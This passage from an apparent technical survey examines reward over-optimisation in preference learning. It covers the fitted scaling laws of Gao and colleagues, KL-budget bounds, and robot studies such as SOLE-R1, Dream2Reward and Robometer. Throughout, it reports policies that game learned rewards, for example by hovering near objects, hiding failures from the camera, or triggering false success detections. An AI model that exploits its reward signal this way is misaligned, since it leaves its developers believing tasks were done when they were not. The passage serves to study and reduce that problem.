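Tien and colleagues recommend wider data coverage and suggest choosing new comparisons actively during training. They ran a preliminary test of fresh feedback over 50 rounds. In each round, they took ten rollouts from the latest policy, had the program compare them with one another and with the old ones, and continued training the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policies were still poor. This contrasts with the Atari experiments described earlier, in which continued feedback prevented persistent reward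 hacking. They also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, using a frozen classifier like the one above, but the policy exploited the penalty too.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) had some success with active questioning in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. They built six small grid-world tasks with misleading cues. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as the agent moves, so still water usually means the agent has reached the goal and stopped. A reward model can then learn to reward still water anywhere.

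The method picks the rollout whose rank would be most informative for the reward model, then asks for comparisons until it has placed that rollout in an ordered list. Each placement also determines how the new rollout compares with all the others in the list. In a task with a lava barrier, the average return over five runs was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning, mainly because fewer runs learned the misleading cue. The statistical evidence is modest, and every method did badly in the task of walking to a particular door. Two other active methods, which chose one pair at a time, often did no better than ordinary preference learning.

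Such a method can only choose from the rollouts it has. In the tasks where Chen and colleagues made the goal's position or colour misleading, about 10% of training scenes broke the pattern, so there were useful counterexamples to choose. Tien and colleagues had already compared every pair of their rollouts, and asking for those comparisons in a better order would not have added a rollout with the spoon behind the head.

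Later experiments confirm that the variety of the data can matter more than its quantity. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained reward models to favour a simulated robot that handled the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. A reward model trained only on images of the pulling task ranked every held-out pair correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.053 once the cubes swapped colours. Random guessing would have scored about 0.5, so the model was evidently following colour. Training one model on four tasks, two where the larger cube was red and two where it was blue, raised accuracy after the swap to 0.587. In a version with numerical inputs, increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped the standard methods.

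The same researchers improved the results further by attaching a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". Their method represents a rollout and a reason as vectors, then splits the rollout's vector into a part that points along the reason's vector and a remainder. Training requires the first part to account for the preference. With reasons, accuracy on the colour-swapped pulling task reached 0.980. In the numerical version, policies trained on these rewards also succeeded more often. Giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons still brought much of the benefit, which matters because people would have to supply the reasons.

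A reward model can also learn which inputs to ignore. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024) repeatedly removed a network's weakest input connections and grew new ones, and their robots learned even when 95% of the inputs were random numbers unrelated to the task. The arm's speed in Reacher is harder to filter out than this noise because it did correlate with reward in the training data.

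*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to decide which inputs matter for an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". Training then penalises the reward model if randomly altering the other inputs changes its score. This might have stopped the spinning arm, but it would not have corrected the feeding robot, because any sensible list of relevant inputs includes the positions of the spoon and the mouth.

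*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) describes the method closest to supplying the missing comparison. A person corrects the robot by moving an object while the robot's motion stays the same. In the test scene, the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. Moving the arm away took it further from both objects, and none of the four models learned that only the laptop mattered. When the researchers moved the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right area to avoid. In the feeding task, a person could keep the spoon still and move the patient's head to the other side of it. The study was small, and the researchers made the corrections themselves and did not train a policy on the results.

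### How far the synthetic data weakens the result

A program made the comparisons in the feeding experiment, and the inputs were lists of numbers such as joint angles and positions. The result may not apply when people judge camera images.

The perfect labels make the main finding more convincing because they rule out human error as the cause, but they leave open how large the problem would be with human judges. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared a crowd's answers with a program's on three simulated movement tasks and found that synthetic labels are a good proxy for human ones only in some circumstances. People make mistakes that the program did not, and the simulated mistakes made the problem worse. But people can also give reasons or point out that a robot is doing something absurd.

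Using images instead of numerical inputs is unlikely to remove the problem. In the cube experiments, a standard reward model's accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task was 0.540 with numerical inputs and 0.167 with images. However, that colour cue was deliberate and matched the correct answer in every training pair. The cue in Feeding comes from the task itself, since feeding a person involves keeping the spoon in front of their face.

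Evidence from human data on a real robot is still limited. For *Masked IRL*, two experts guided a real arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations. Each learned reward was then used to pick the best trajectory from a recorded set. The gap between the chosen trajectory and the best available one was 44.8% smaller when the reward model used the language model's list of relevant inputs than when it received only the instruction. This suggests that irrelevant inputs also distort rewards learned from human data. But the rewards only ranked existing trajectories, so the experiment didn't test whether a policy would exploit their errors.

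The size of the networks is a more serious limitation than the labels. Tien and colleagues trained a small reward network on a few hundred rollouts, without pretraining. A reward model built on a vision-language model may well give a low score to a spoon behind someone's head, and a policy that starts from human demonstrations may never put it there. The success rate of 0.603 is therefore a poor guide to how often a current robot would fail. However, the 2026 cup-stacking experiment showed that pretraining has not removed such errors.

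## Measuring over-optimisation: how true reward rises and then falls

Tien and colleagues compared their policies mainly at the end of training. This can show that a robot has gone wrong, but not whether it was better halfway through or when training should have stopped. Finding that out requires measuring the true reward many times during training. The most systematic measurements of this kind come from work on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) recorded how the true reward rises and then falls as optimisation continues, and fitted formulas to the results. Their policies wrote text, so the numbers do not carry over to robot arms, although some of the reasoning may.

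### A reward model in place of the human

Plotting one such curve with human judges would take a very large number of labels. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

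They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. In the other, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy's highest-scoring one becomes the output. The language model's parameters stay the same, but a larger n selects more strongly, and the KL divergence follows from n alone. To see why, rank all possible responses by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1. A single response is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of n falls at position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. If there are no ties, averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected responses gives

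KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of ten responses moves the output 1.4 nats away from the reference policy, and picking the best of 1,000 moves it 5.9 nats.

One test question was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Given ten responses, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Given 100, it selected a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34. Given 30,000, it selected a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single question fluctuate like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

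This design can't detect errors in the gold model. Gao and colleagues cite the 2017 grasping robot, where the human labels were wrong, as an example of the kind of error it misses.

### Two fitted curves

For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Raising the probability of some behaviour from 50% to 60% gives 0.020 nats, while raising it to 70% gives 0.082, about four times as much for twice the change. Gao and colleagues therefore used the square root of the divergence, d, as their measure of distance. They set the initial policy's average gold score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. Two formulas fitted the averages well:

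best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

Loosely, *a* describes the gain from optimisation and *b* describes the losses that build up with distance. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the score is a²/(4b). The score returns to zero at d = a/b, twice as far out as the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the score is b·e^(a/b − 1). The score returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

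The following example uses invented coefficients for best-of-n, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Number of responses, n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The curve is fairly flat near the top, so stopping at 1,000 responses instead of 147 would lose only 5% of the gain. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score peaks at d ≈ 2.7 (7.4 nats) and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4 (55 nats).

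Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then accurately predicted the scores in tests with up to 60,000. They chose both this formula and the one for reinforcement learning by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

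*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise and fall in the performance of language models that learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With a loose limit on divergence, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for either formula.

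### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks, mainly because b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning, a hardly depended on the proxy's size, but the peak's height depends exponentially on a/b, so even a modest fall in b matters. With a = 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many new comparisons helped considerably, but going through the same ones four times made no difference. The threshold for robots may be quite different, since the simulated robots in the 2017 study learned well from 700 comparisons.

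Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, who tested only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The more capable policy therefore did not exploit the reward model sooner. Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest models over-optimised most, but in their methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy also means a weaker reward model.

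Gao and colleagues found that subtracting a KL penalty from the reward raised the proxy score at a given divergence from the reference policy, but did not measurably improve the gold score. Policies trained with the penalty followed the same gold-score curve as those trained without it but stopped earlier along it, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and other constraints on the policy may behave differently.

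KL divergence is also a poor scale for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Some of a policy's movement is unrelated to the reward. A robot that learns to approach a cup from the left instead of the right may add many nats of KL without getting better or worse at picking it up. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

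They also suggest an interpretation of the coefficients. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, and the expected gain in true reward is only a fraction of the gain in proxy score:

Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)]

If the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. This kind of error reduces the gain from optimisation but never makes the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues associate this error with *a*. They attribute the fall, and most of *b*, to the policy leaving the region where the reward model's rules hold. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but not beyond a certain length. The spoon that moved past the mouth is an example of the same problem in a robot.

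If that is right, refitting the reward model along the way should help. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to k rounds of training, each with a reward model fitted to fresh feedback and each covering an equal share of the distance:

R(d) = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a policy that reaches d = 4 in one round gains 1.23, and one that reaches it in two rounds gains 2.61. They did not test this prediction. It depends on a and b staying the same in every round and on the distances adding up, and it must fail for very large k. In the earlier experiments, fresh feedback helped in the Atari games but not in the test by Tien and colleagues.

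### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, meaning the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

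√min(log M, K)

Aouad and colleagues use a deliberately simple model. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy chooses without information about the rewards. They prove that, under these assumptions, no policy can gain more than σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

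One half of the proof shows how the divergence budget limits the gain. Responses far above the average are rare under the reference policy, and making them common increases the divergence from that policy. In a normal distribution, the chance of a response at least x standard deviations above the average shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2), so concentrating on such responses requires a divergence of about x²/2 nats. A budget of K nats therefore allows a gain of about √(2K) standard deviations. The formal argument uses a standard inequality, which limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This limit is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

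The number of comparisons also limits the reward the policy can expect. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM on average suit a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the policy can expect only an average reward from choosing one. At best, it picks the highest of about 2pM draws from the normal distribution, and the expected maximum of N draws grows only as σ√(2·ln N).

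To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals their full ranking. The policy then draws up to e^K of the suitable responses at random and picks the highest-ranked, which uses at most K nats. For large M and K, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit, even when the labels contain random errors.

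The result implies that the budget should grow as ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data's information unused, and a larger one lets the policy move further than the data can guide it. Each tenfold increase in data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. If p is 0.01, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the suggested budget from 4.6 to 9.2 nats and the upper limit on the gain from 3.3 to 4.5 standard deviations. Developers rarely know p, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing the first one.

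The theorem puts an upper limit on true reward but does not imply that true reward will fall. In the construction above, the proxy is the best estimate that the comparisons allow, so a response that nobody compared gets an average score. A real neural network may give such a response a very high score, which can turn the plateau into a decline.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. Four candidate formulas, each with two adjustable constants, fitted the smallest proxy's results as follows:

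| Gain grows in proportion to | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The returns from extra data clearly diminish fast, but √(log M) and log M fit these figures almost equally well. With noisy labels, log M fitted this proxy slightly better. The two larger proxies give stronger support for the square root, which predicted their results significantly better than log M when the labels were noise-free. In all these tests, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that a fixed language model had already written. They did not train a policy or use human labels, so the budget rule is untested in ordinary reinforcement learning.

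### Why an imperfect proxy need not cause a fall

Every learned reward contains errors, but some of them are harmless. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. A proxy that scores every response three points too high still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n selects the same responses as it would with the true reward. For a robot, this holds if the reward model gives one score per rollout. A constant added at every time step could do harm, because the robot could collect more reward by taking longer to finish.

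The true reward can also rise steadily, decline immediately, or fall and then rise, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They state a theorem that for best-of-n and similar methods, the average true reward changes direction at most once whenever the true reward is bounded. This is too general. Suppose responses are ranked by the proxy, and the true reward is 0 in the bottom half, 1 from there to the 90th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.9th and 1 above that. The average true reward is then 0.40 for a single response, 0.61 for the best of 3, 0.07 for the best of 30 and 0.95 for the best of 3,000, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-n, the theorem does hold if the true reward has only one peak along the proxy's ranking.

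Errors among the highest-scoring outputs matter most, because optimisation makes those outputs common. Suppose the proxy is wrong only about the 1% of responses it scores highest. A single response comes from this group 1% of the time, but the response the proxy scores highest out of 10 comes from it 10% of the time, out of 100 63% of the time, and out of 500 99% of the time. Errors in ranking the bottom half soon stop mattering, because the highest-scoring of 10 responses comes from there only about once in a thousand prompts.

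Khalaf and colleagues tested this with 60,000 responses to one prompt. They set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where they made the two disagree. Under best-of-n, the true reward rose and then collapsed as n increased. A softer selection rule, which favours high scores without always taking the highest, reduced this loss. When only the top 5% of responses had wrong scores, the softer rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. Choosing how soft to make the rule requires a one-time calibration with some true scores.

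The same pattern appears in the policy with the best trade-off between reward and divergence, where a response's weight grows exponentially with its proxy score. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates exact curves for this policy under different kinds of proxy error. If the proxy reverses the order of the best responses, the policy performs acceptably at small divergences, but its performance then falls sharply. A proxy that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly still gives close to the best possible result at moderate divergences.

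Zhang and colleagues also tried this in training, with a reward based on a checklist for each prompt. They refined the checklists by asking a language model what distinguished one response from another. On medical questions, the trained policy won 22.4% of comparisons with a stronger model when the refinement used a pair of good responses, 26.5% when it used a pair of excellent ones and 34.4% when it used four varied pairs of excellent ones. The method benefits from having the same language model write the checklists and judge the comparisons, but this was true of all three versions.

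Comparisons between poor rollouts can still be useful to a robot developer, because which outputs count as top depends on the policy. Even the best rollouts of untrained policies, such as the relearners of McKinney and colleagues, are poor.

The calculation in *Chasing the Tail* also assumes that equally good outputs get equal proxy scores. Robot failures often break this assumption. Dropping the object and hovering in front of it both earn no true reward, but only hovering looks like a success, so it can get a higher proxy score. Correct labels therefore matter most for failures that closely resemble successes.

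### What robot experiments have measured

In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tracked both the learned reward and the true success rate while training simulated robots. They compared their reward model, also called Dream2Reward, with Robo-Dopamine, which estimates progress. A robot can get a high progress score by reaching a scene that looks like a late stage of the task, even if its last movement was a mistake. Dream2Reward instead scores the most recent half-second of motion.

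A network trained only on successful demonstrations takes the instruction and recent images, and predicts how the scene should change next. It expresses this change as a vector, v. The reward model encodes the change that actually occurred as another vector, u, and compares the two:

score = cos(angle between u and v) × min(‖u‖/‖v‖, ‖v‖/‖u‖)

It then subtracts up to 0.3 if the actual and predicted movements differ in size. A movement in the right direction but twice as large as predicted gets 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. A robot that hardly moves when it should be pushing a door gets about −0.3, however close to the door it is.

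In Task 33 of the LIBERO benchmark, the robot has to close a microwave. Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch against each frozen reward model, with five runs per model, and tested each policy every 5,000 steps up to 300,000. The late gap in the table is the average learned reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, minus the success rate over the last quarter of these tests.

| Measurement on Task 33 | Dream2Reward | Robo-Dopamine |
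|---|---|---|
| Late gap between learned reward and success | 0.001 | 0.222 |
| True success in the 20% of checkpoints with the highest learned reward | 1.00 | 0.005 |

A developer who used Robo-Dopamine's scores to choose a checkpoint would almost always have picked a policy that left the microwave open. The success figure is easier to interpret than the gap, because the gap depends on how the researchers rescaled each reward. The policies trained with Robo-Dopamine also failed at the other task, closing a drawer, while those trained with Dream2Reward succeeded at both tasks almost every time.

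The team that ran this comparison also developed one of the two reward models. They gave both models the same single camera view, although Robo-Dopamine can combine several, and they did not rerun Robometer under the same conditions. Robo-Dopamine also did badly before any optimisation at separating successes from failures in a separate set of 400 real-robot rollouts. It scored 0.41 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, while Robometer scored 0.93 and Dream2Reward 0.95. The microwave result may therefore reflect an unsuitable reward model more than too much optimisation.

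The differences were smaller on real robot arms. Zhang and colleagues used each reward model to label a fixed set of recorded rollouts, then used those labels to guide a policy in four tasks. Over 200 trials per condition, the success rate was 34.5% with Dream2Reward, 28% with Robometer, 22.5% with Robo-Dopamine and 17% with no reward model. Dream2Reward's lead over Robometer was 13 successes, which could be due to chance.

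The microwave experiment also doesn't reproduce the curve from language models. With Robo-Dopamine, the learned reward rose while success stayed near zero, so success never rose and then fell. Zhang and colleagues did not report KL divergence either. Luo and colleagues tracked it and found that wrong-object failures grew with divergence at every checkpoint they examined, while task success fell in two of their most strongly optimised simulated runs. The cup-stacking policy described earlier also got worse, but the published figures cover only the start and end of training.

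These experiments confirm that a robot's learned reward can rise without its true reward rising, and that strong optimisation can reduce success. Lee and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy correlates with the resulting policy's performance, which agrees with the finding that better proxies give better results. None of these robot experiments fitted either of Gao and colleagues' formulas or measured how the peak moves with the size of the reward model or policy. They also didn't test whether a KL penalty merely acts like early stopping, or whether the achievable gain grows as √(log M).

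Time is one obstacle to running such tests on real hardware. A language model can write 147 responses in parallel, but a robot has to carry out all 147 rollouts before anyone can choose the best. At a minute per rollout, one point on the curve takes almost two and a half hours in one scene. A simulator removes most of this time and also provides the true reward, so the first full curves for robots will probably come from simulation.

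## Vision-language models as the only judge of a robot's progress

In the microwave experiment, simulated robots learned two tasks from scratch with a learned reward. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of this kind in *SOLE-R1*, with 40 tasks and eleven models as judges. Every robot began with random actions and learned only from one model's scores of its own video, without demonstrations, success labels or simulator rewards. Robots learned poorly from most of the judges, and those trained with the best-known ones often learned to look successful without completing the task.

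### How SOLE-R1 turns video into reward

SOLE-R1 is also the name of the team's own judge, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. At each step, its input is the instruction, the first frame of the rollout, some recent frames and its previous estimate. It writes a short text about what has changed and then gives a progress score, p, from −100 to 100, where 0 is the starting state. The robot's reward is

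rₜ = ψ × clip(pₜ, −c, c)

where clipping limits the score to the range from −c to c, and ψ sets the scale.

The reward depends on the current score, not on how much it has risen, so a mistakenly high score keeps adding reward for as long as the robot can sustain it. Suppose ψ is 0.01, c is 100 and a rollout lasts 20 steps. A robot that receives nothing for five steps and then holds a pose with a mistaken score of 80 receives a total of 15 × 0.8 = 12. A robot that works for 15 steps at an average score of 40 and then finishes the task receives 15 × 0.4 + 5 × 1 = 11, which is less than the false pose receives even without discounting.

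Schroeder and colleagues therefore put many failures in the training data. In a simulator, they inserted random actions at different points in expert demonstrations, and the robot then either recovered or failed. They calculated progress from the gripper's distance to the object and the object's distance to the goal. For pick-and-place tasks, they spread the rollouts evenly over seven stages, from failing to approach the object to putting it down in the right place. They couldn't insert actions into existing videos of real robots, so they played short stretches backwards and lowered the progress labels to match.

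This produced 1.2 million examples from 41,000 videos. The team added general training data on spatial relations and differences between images. After supervised training, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for progress estimates close to the correct value.

### Results on 40 tasks

The tasks included opening windows, pressing buttons and lifting cubes, in four simulators and on a real arm. Robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the judge, 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini-3-Pro. Most of the specialised reward models produced almost no success. The exceptions were in the Meta-World simulator, where Robometer, RoboReward and an older model called ReWiND exceeded 40% on four tasks.

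The success criterion was lenient: a rollout counted as a success if the robot met the condition at any moment, even if it lifted a can briefly and then dropped it. The real-arm results come from a single training run per task. The tasks were new to SOLE-R1, but one of the simulators, LIBERO, was not entirely new, because the model's training data included about 500,000 planning and reasoning examples from it. The progress labels in the training data came from other sources.

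The general-purpose models also had less information. SOLE-R1 had views from an external camera and a camera on the robot's wrist, while GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had only the external view of the current and previous steps. Schroeder and colleagues chose this arrangement after trying several on ten Meta-World tasks, where adding the wrist view made the general-purpose models less useful. When given both views of the real arm, these models sometimes described several robots. The choice was reasonable, but it left them with a single camera, as in the 2017 grasping experiment. They also took eight or nine seconds per frame, compared with one second for SOLE-R1, so they scored only half the frames on the real arm. The experiment therefore compares complete set-ups, including prompts, cameras and speed.

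### Perceived and true success

For each task, Schroeder and colleagues plotted the trained policy's perceived success against its true success. Perceived success is the highest progress score in a rollout, averaged over rollouts. True success is calculated the same way from the ground-truth reward, which neither the policy nor the judge had access to during training.

Failed tasks fall into two regions of the plot. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the policy has found behaviour that the judge overrates, which is reward hacking. If both are low, the signal was too weak. The judge scored the robot's failures correctly but rewarded small improvements too little for the policy to learn to finish the task. For example, a robot might hover near a drawer handle or tap it repeatedly, with a low score throughout. Most failures with GPT-5 and the Gemini models were reward hacking,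 while most with SOLE-R1 came from a weak signal.

For a developer who has only the judge's scores, a weak signal is a safer failure than reward hacking. The scores stay low, so the developer knows that training hasn't worked. After reward hacking the scores are high, and someone has to watch the robot to discover that it is failing at the task. Longer training may also help when the signal is weak, but it gives a policy that has found a loophole more time to perfect it.

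The researchers reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. Three kinds of visual error recurred with every judge:

- **Missed events.** A latch releases or a finger touches a button between two frames, and the score doesn't rise.
- **Ambiguous states.** The gripper hides the object, so the images don't show whether the robot has grasped it.
- **Misleading appearance.** The gripper is next to a handle or the object is lined up with its container, and the judge gives partial credit although nothing has moved.

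A fourth error, which the team calls hallucinated success, was the most common for the general-purpose models. The judge reports success even though the images contradict it, for instance by treating a hidden object as lifted.

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed event | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Ambiguous state | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Misleading appearance | 15% | 18% | 20% |
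| Hallucinated success | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

These are shares of each judge's failures, so they do not measure how often a judge was wrong overall. They do explain the plot, because SOLE-R1's two most common errors tend to keep the score too low, which slows learning. Hallucinated success raises the score, which encourages reward hacking. The hand in front of the camera in 2017 fooled people in the same way, but a person who knew about the trick could look for it, whereas a frozen model keeps making the same mistake.

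### What failed rollouts add to the training data

Schroeder and colleagues retrained SOLE-R1, leaving out parts of the training recipe, and repeated the robot experiments. Without the written reasoning, the scores became flatter and noisier, and more tasks failed because the signal was weak. Without the general spatial and temporal data, success fell and reward hacking increased.

The most informative version learned progress only from expert videos, including artificially reversed clips, so it could not simply predict that progress always rises. But reward hacking increased substantially, as policies learned to score well by hovering near an object or hiding a failure from the camera. A reversed clip of a good grasp never shows a gripper closing beside the object and rising empty, a failure common in untrained robots.

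Robometer, the progress reward model that failed on cup stacking earlier, uses failed rollouts in a different way. It is difficult to say whether a robot that carried a cup halfway and dropped it made 40% or 60% progress, but easy to say that it did worse than a robot that put the cup on the shelf. Liang and colleagues therefore trained Robometer on the sum of three losses:

L = L_progress + L_preference + L_success

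The progress loss compares the model's progress estimate for each frame with the label, where one exists. The preference loss trains the model to predict which of two videos carries out an instruction better. Both videos always have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. The model can still learn from a failed rollout without a progress label through this loss. The success loss trains a separate output that estimates whether the task is complete.

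Two other kinds of pair need no recorded failures. In a wrong-instruction pair, the video that doesn't match the instruction is ranked lower, however well the robot performs, and its progress label is 0 in every frame. In a rewound pair, the progress labels fall while the clip runs backwards.

Liang and colleagues tested these additions on recordings from robots and scenes outside the training data. The ranking score in the table is Kendall's τ, the share of rollout pairs that the model orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly.

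| Training | Correlation with elapsed time, successful videos | Ranking of good and bad rollouts | Average score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preferences, no failed rollouts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preferences and failed rollouts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there are no ties, a ranking score of 0.31 means the model orders about 65% of pairs correctly, and 0.64 means 82%. The correlation with elapsed time hardly changed, so a developer relying on that common metric would have seen no benefit from training on failures. In two simulated tasks, policies also learned faster with the version trained on failures than with those trained without them.

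Removing the rewound clips from the full recipe lowered the ranking score the most, from 0.64 to 0.48. This is compatible with the SOLE-R1 result, where reversed clips gave too little protection, because such clips can teach a model a good deal about failure and still leave errors for a policy to find. Robometer's score comes from ranking recorded videos, while the SOLE-R1 result comes from policies that were free to search for errors.

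Lee and colleagues found that constructed failures greatly improved RoboReward, their model for grading whole rollouts from 1 to 5. To make these failures, one model describes a successful video, another proposes instructions that the robot fulfilled only partly or not at all, and a final check discards doubtful cases. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot receives a low grade for "clean the pot". With these examples and shortened videos, the smaller version of RoboReward had an average error of 0.845 grades, compared with 1.450 without either.

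On a subset of real successes and failures from one type of robot, however, adding the constructed failures to the training data barely changed the error (0.806 with them, 0.797 without). The training data already contained real failures from that robot, which were enough for that robot but did not prepare the model for others. Part of the overall improvement may also reflect the test itself, because Lee and colleagues built many of its failures by the same methods as the training examples, although people checked every test label.

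All three teams found that training a reward model on failures improves it, and the cup-stacking experiment showed the same on a real arm. The source of the failures still limits what the model can learn. Random actions produce many clumsy mistakes, but a policy under training repeats the particular mistakes that the reward model scores highly. SOLE-R1 stays frozen while the robot learns, so those mistakes never enter its training data.

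### Forty-five false successes on a real arm

Liang and colleagues also compared Robometer with RoboReward in live training. A Franka arm had to move a bowl from a tall dish rack to a cluttered table. Its starting policy, the vision-language-action model π₀, succeeded in 20% of rollouts. This model turns random noise into movements. The learning algorithm left π₀ unchanged and trained a small network to choose the noise, which steers the arm towards movements π₀ can already produce.

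The reward model provided a progress score and also decided when the task was complete. The arm lost one point at every step until the reward model detected success, which ended the rollout. A false detection therefore brought the rollout's best reward and stopped the penalties. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes of robot time, the results were:

| Reward model | Correct success detections during training | False success detections during training | Success after training (20 trials) |
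|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |
| RoboReward (4 billion parameters) | 6 | 45 | 55% |

Liang and colleagues attribute RoboReward's false detections to its tendency to give the top score when the arm moved something other than the bowl. They did not report how many of the 45 involved the wrong object. The table also leaves out successes that either model failed to detect.

Fewer than one in eight of the successes that RoboReward detected were real, yet the arm's success rate still rose from 20% to 55%. A developer who compared only the success rates before and after training might not have suspected that most of the rewarded attempts were failures.

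In a second task, the arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, but RoboReward did not improve it. When the arm dropped the corn beside the pot, RoboReward often gave the attempt the maximum score, and the system moved on to the lid. The trained arm often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack.

The way the experiment used RoboReward may have contributed to these errors. Lee and colleagues designed it to grade finished rollouts, but the experiment also used it to detect success during rollouts, and each additional check is another chance for a mistake. If each check has a 2% chance of a false detection and the errors are independent, 30 checks produce at least one false detection in 45% of failed rollouts. Liang and colleagues also used the smaller version of RoboReward, which has a larger grading error than the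 8-billion-parameter version (0.845 compared with 0.665).

Robometer's lack of errors on the bowl task is encouraging, but its wrong-instruction pairs may not fully train it to tell objects apart. The two videos in each pair come from anywhere in the dataset, so they often show different rooms and robots, and the model can detect the mismatch from the background. It is harder to recognise that the arm has picked up the wrong one of two bowls on the same table. The next section examines Robometer on a drawer task that requires this kind of distinction.

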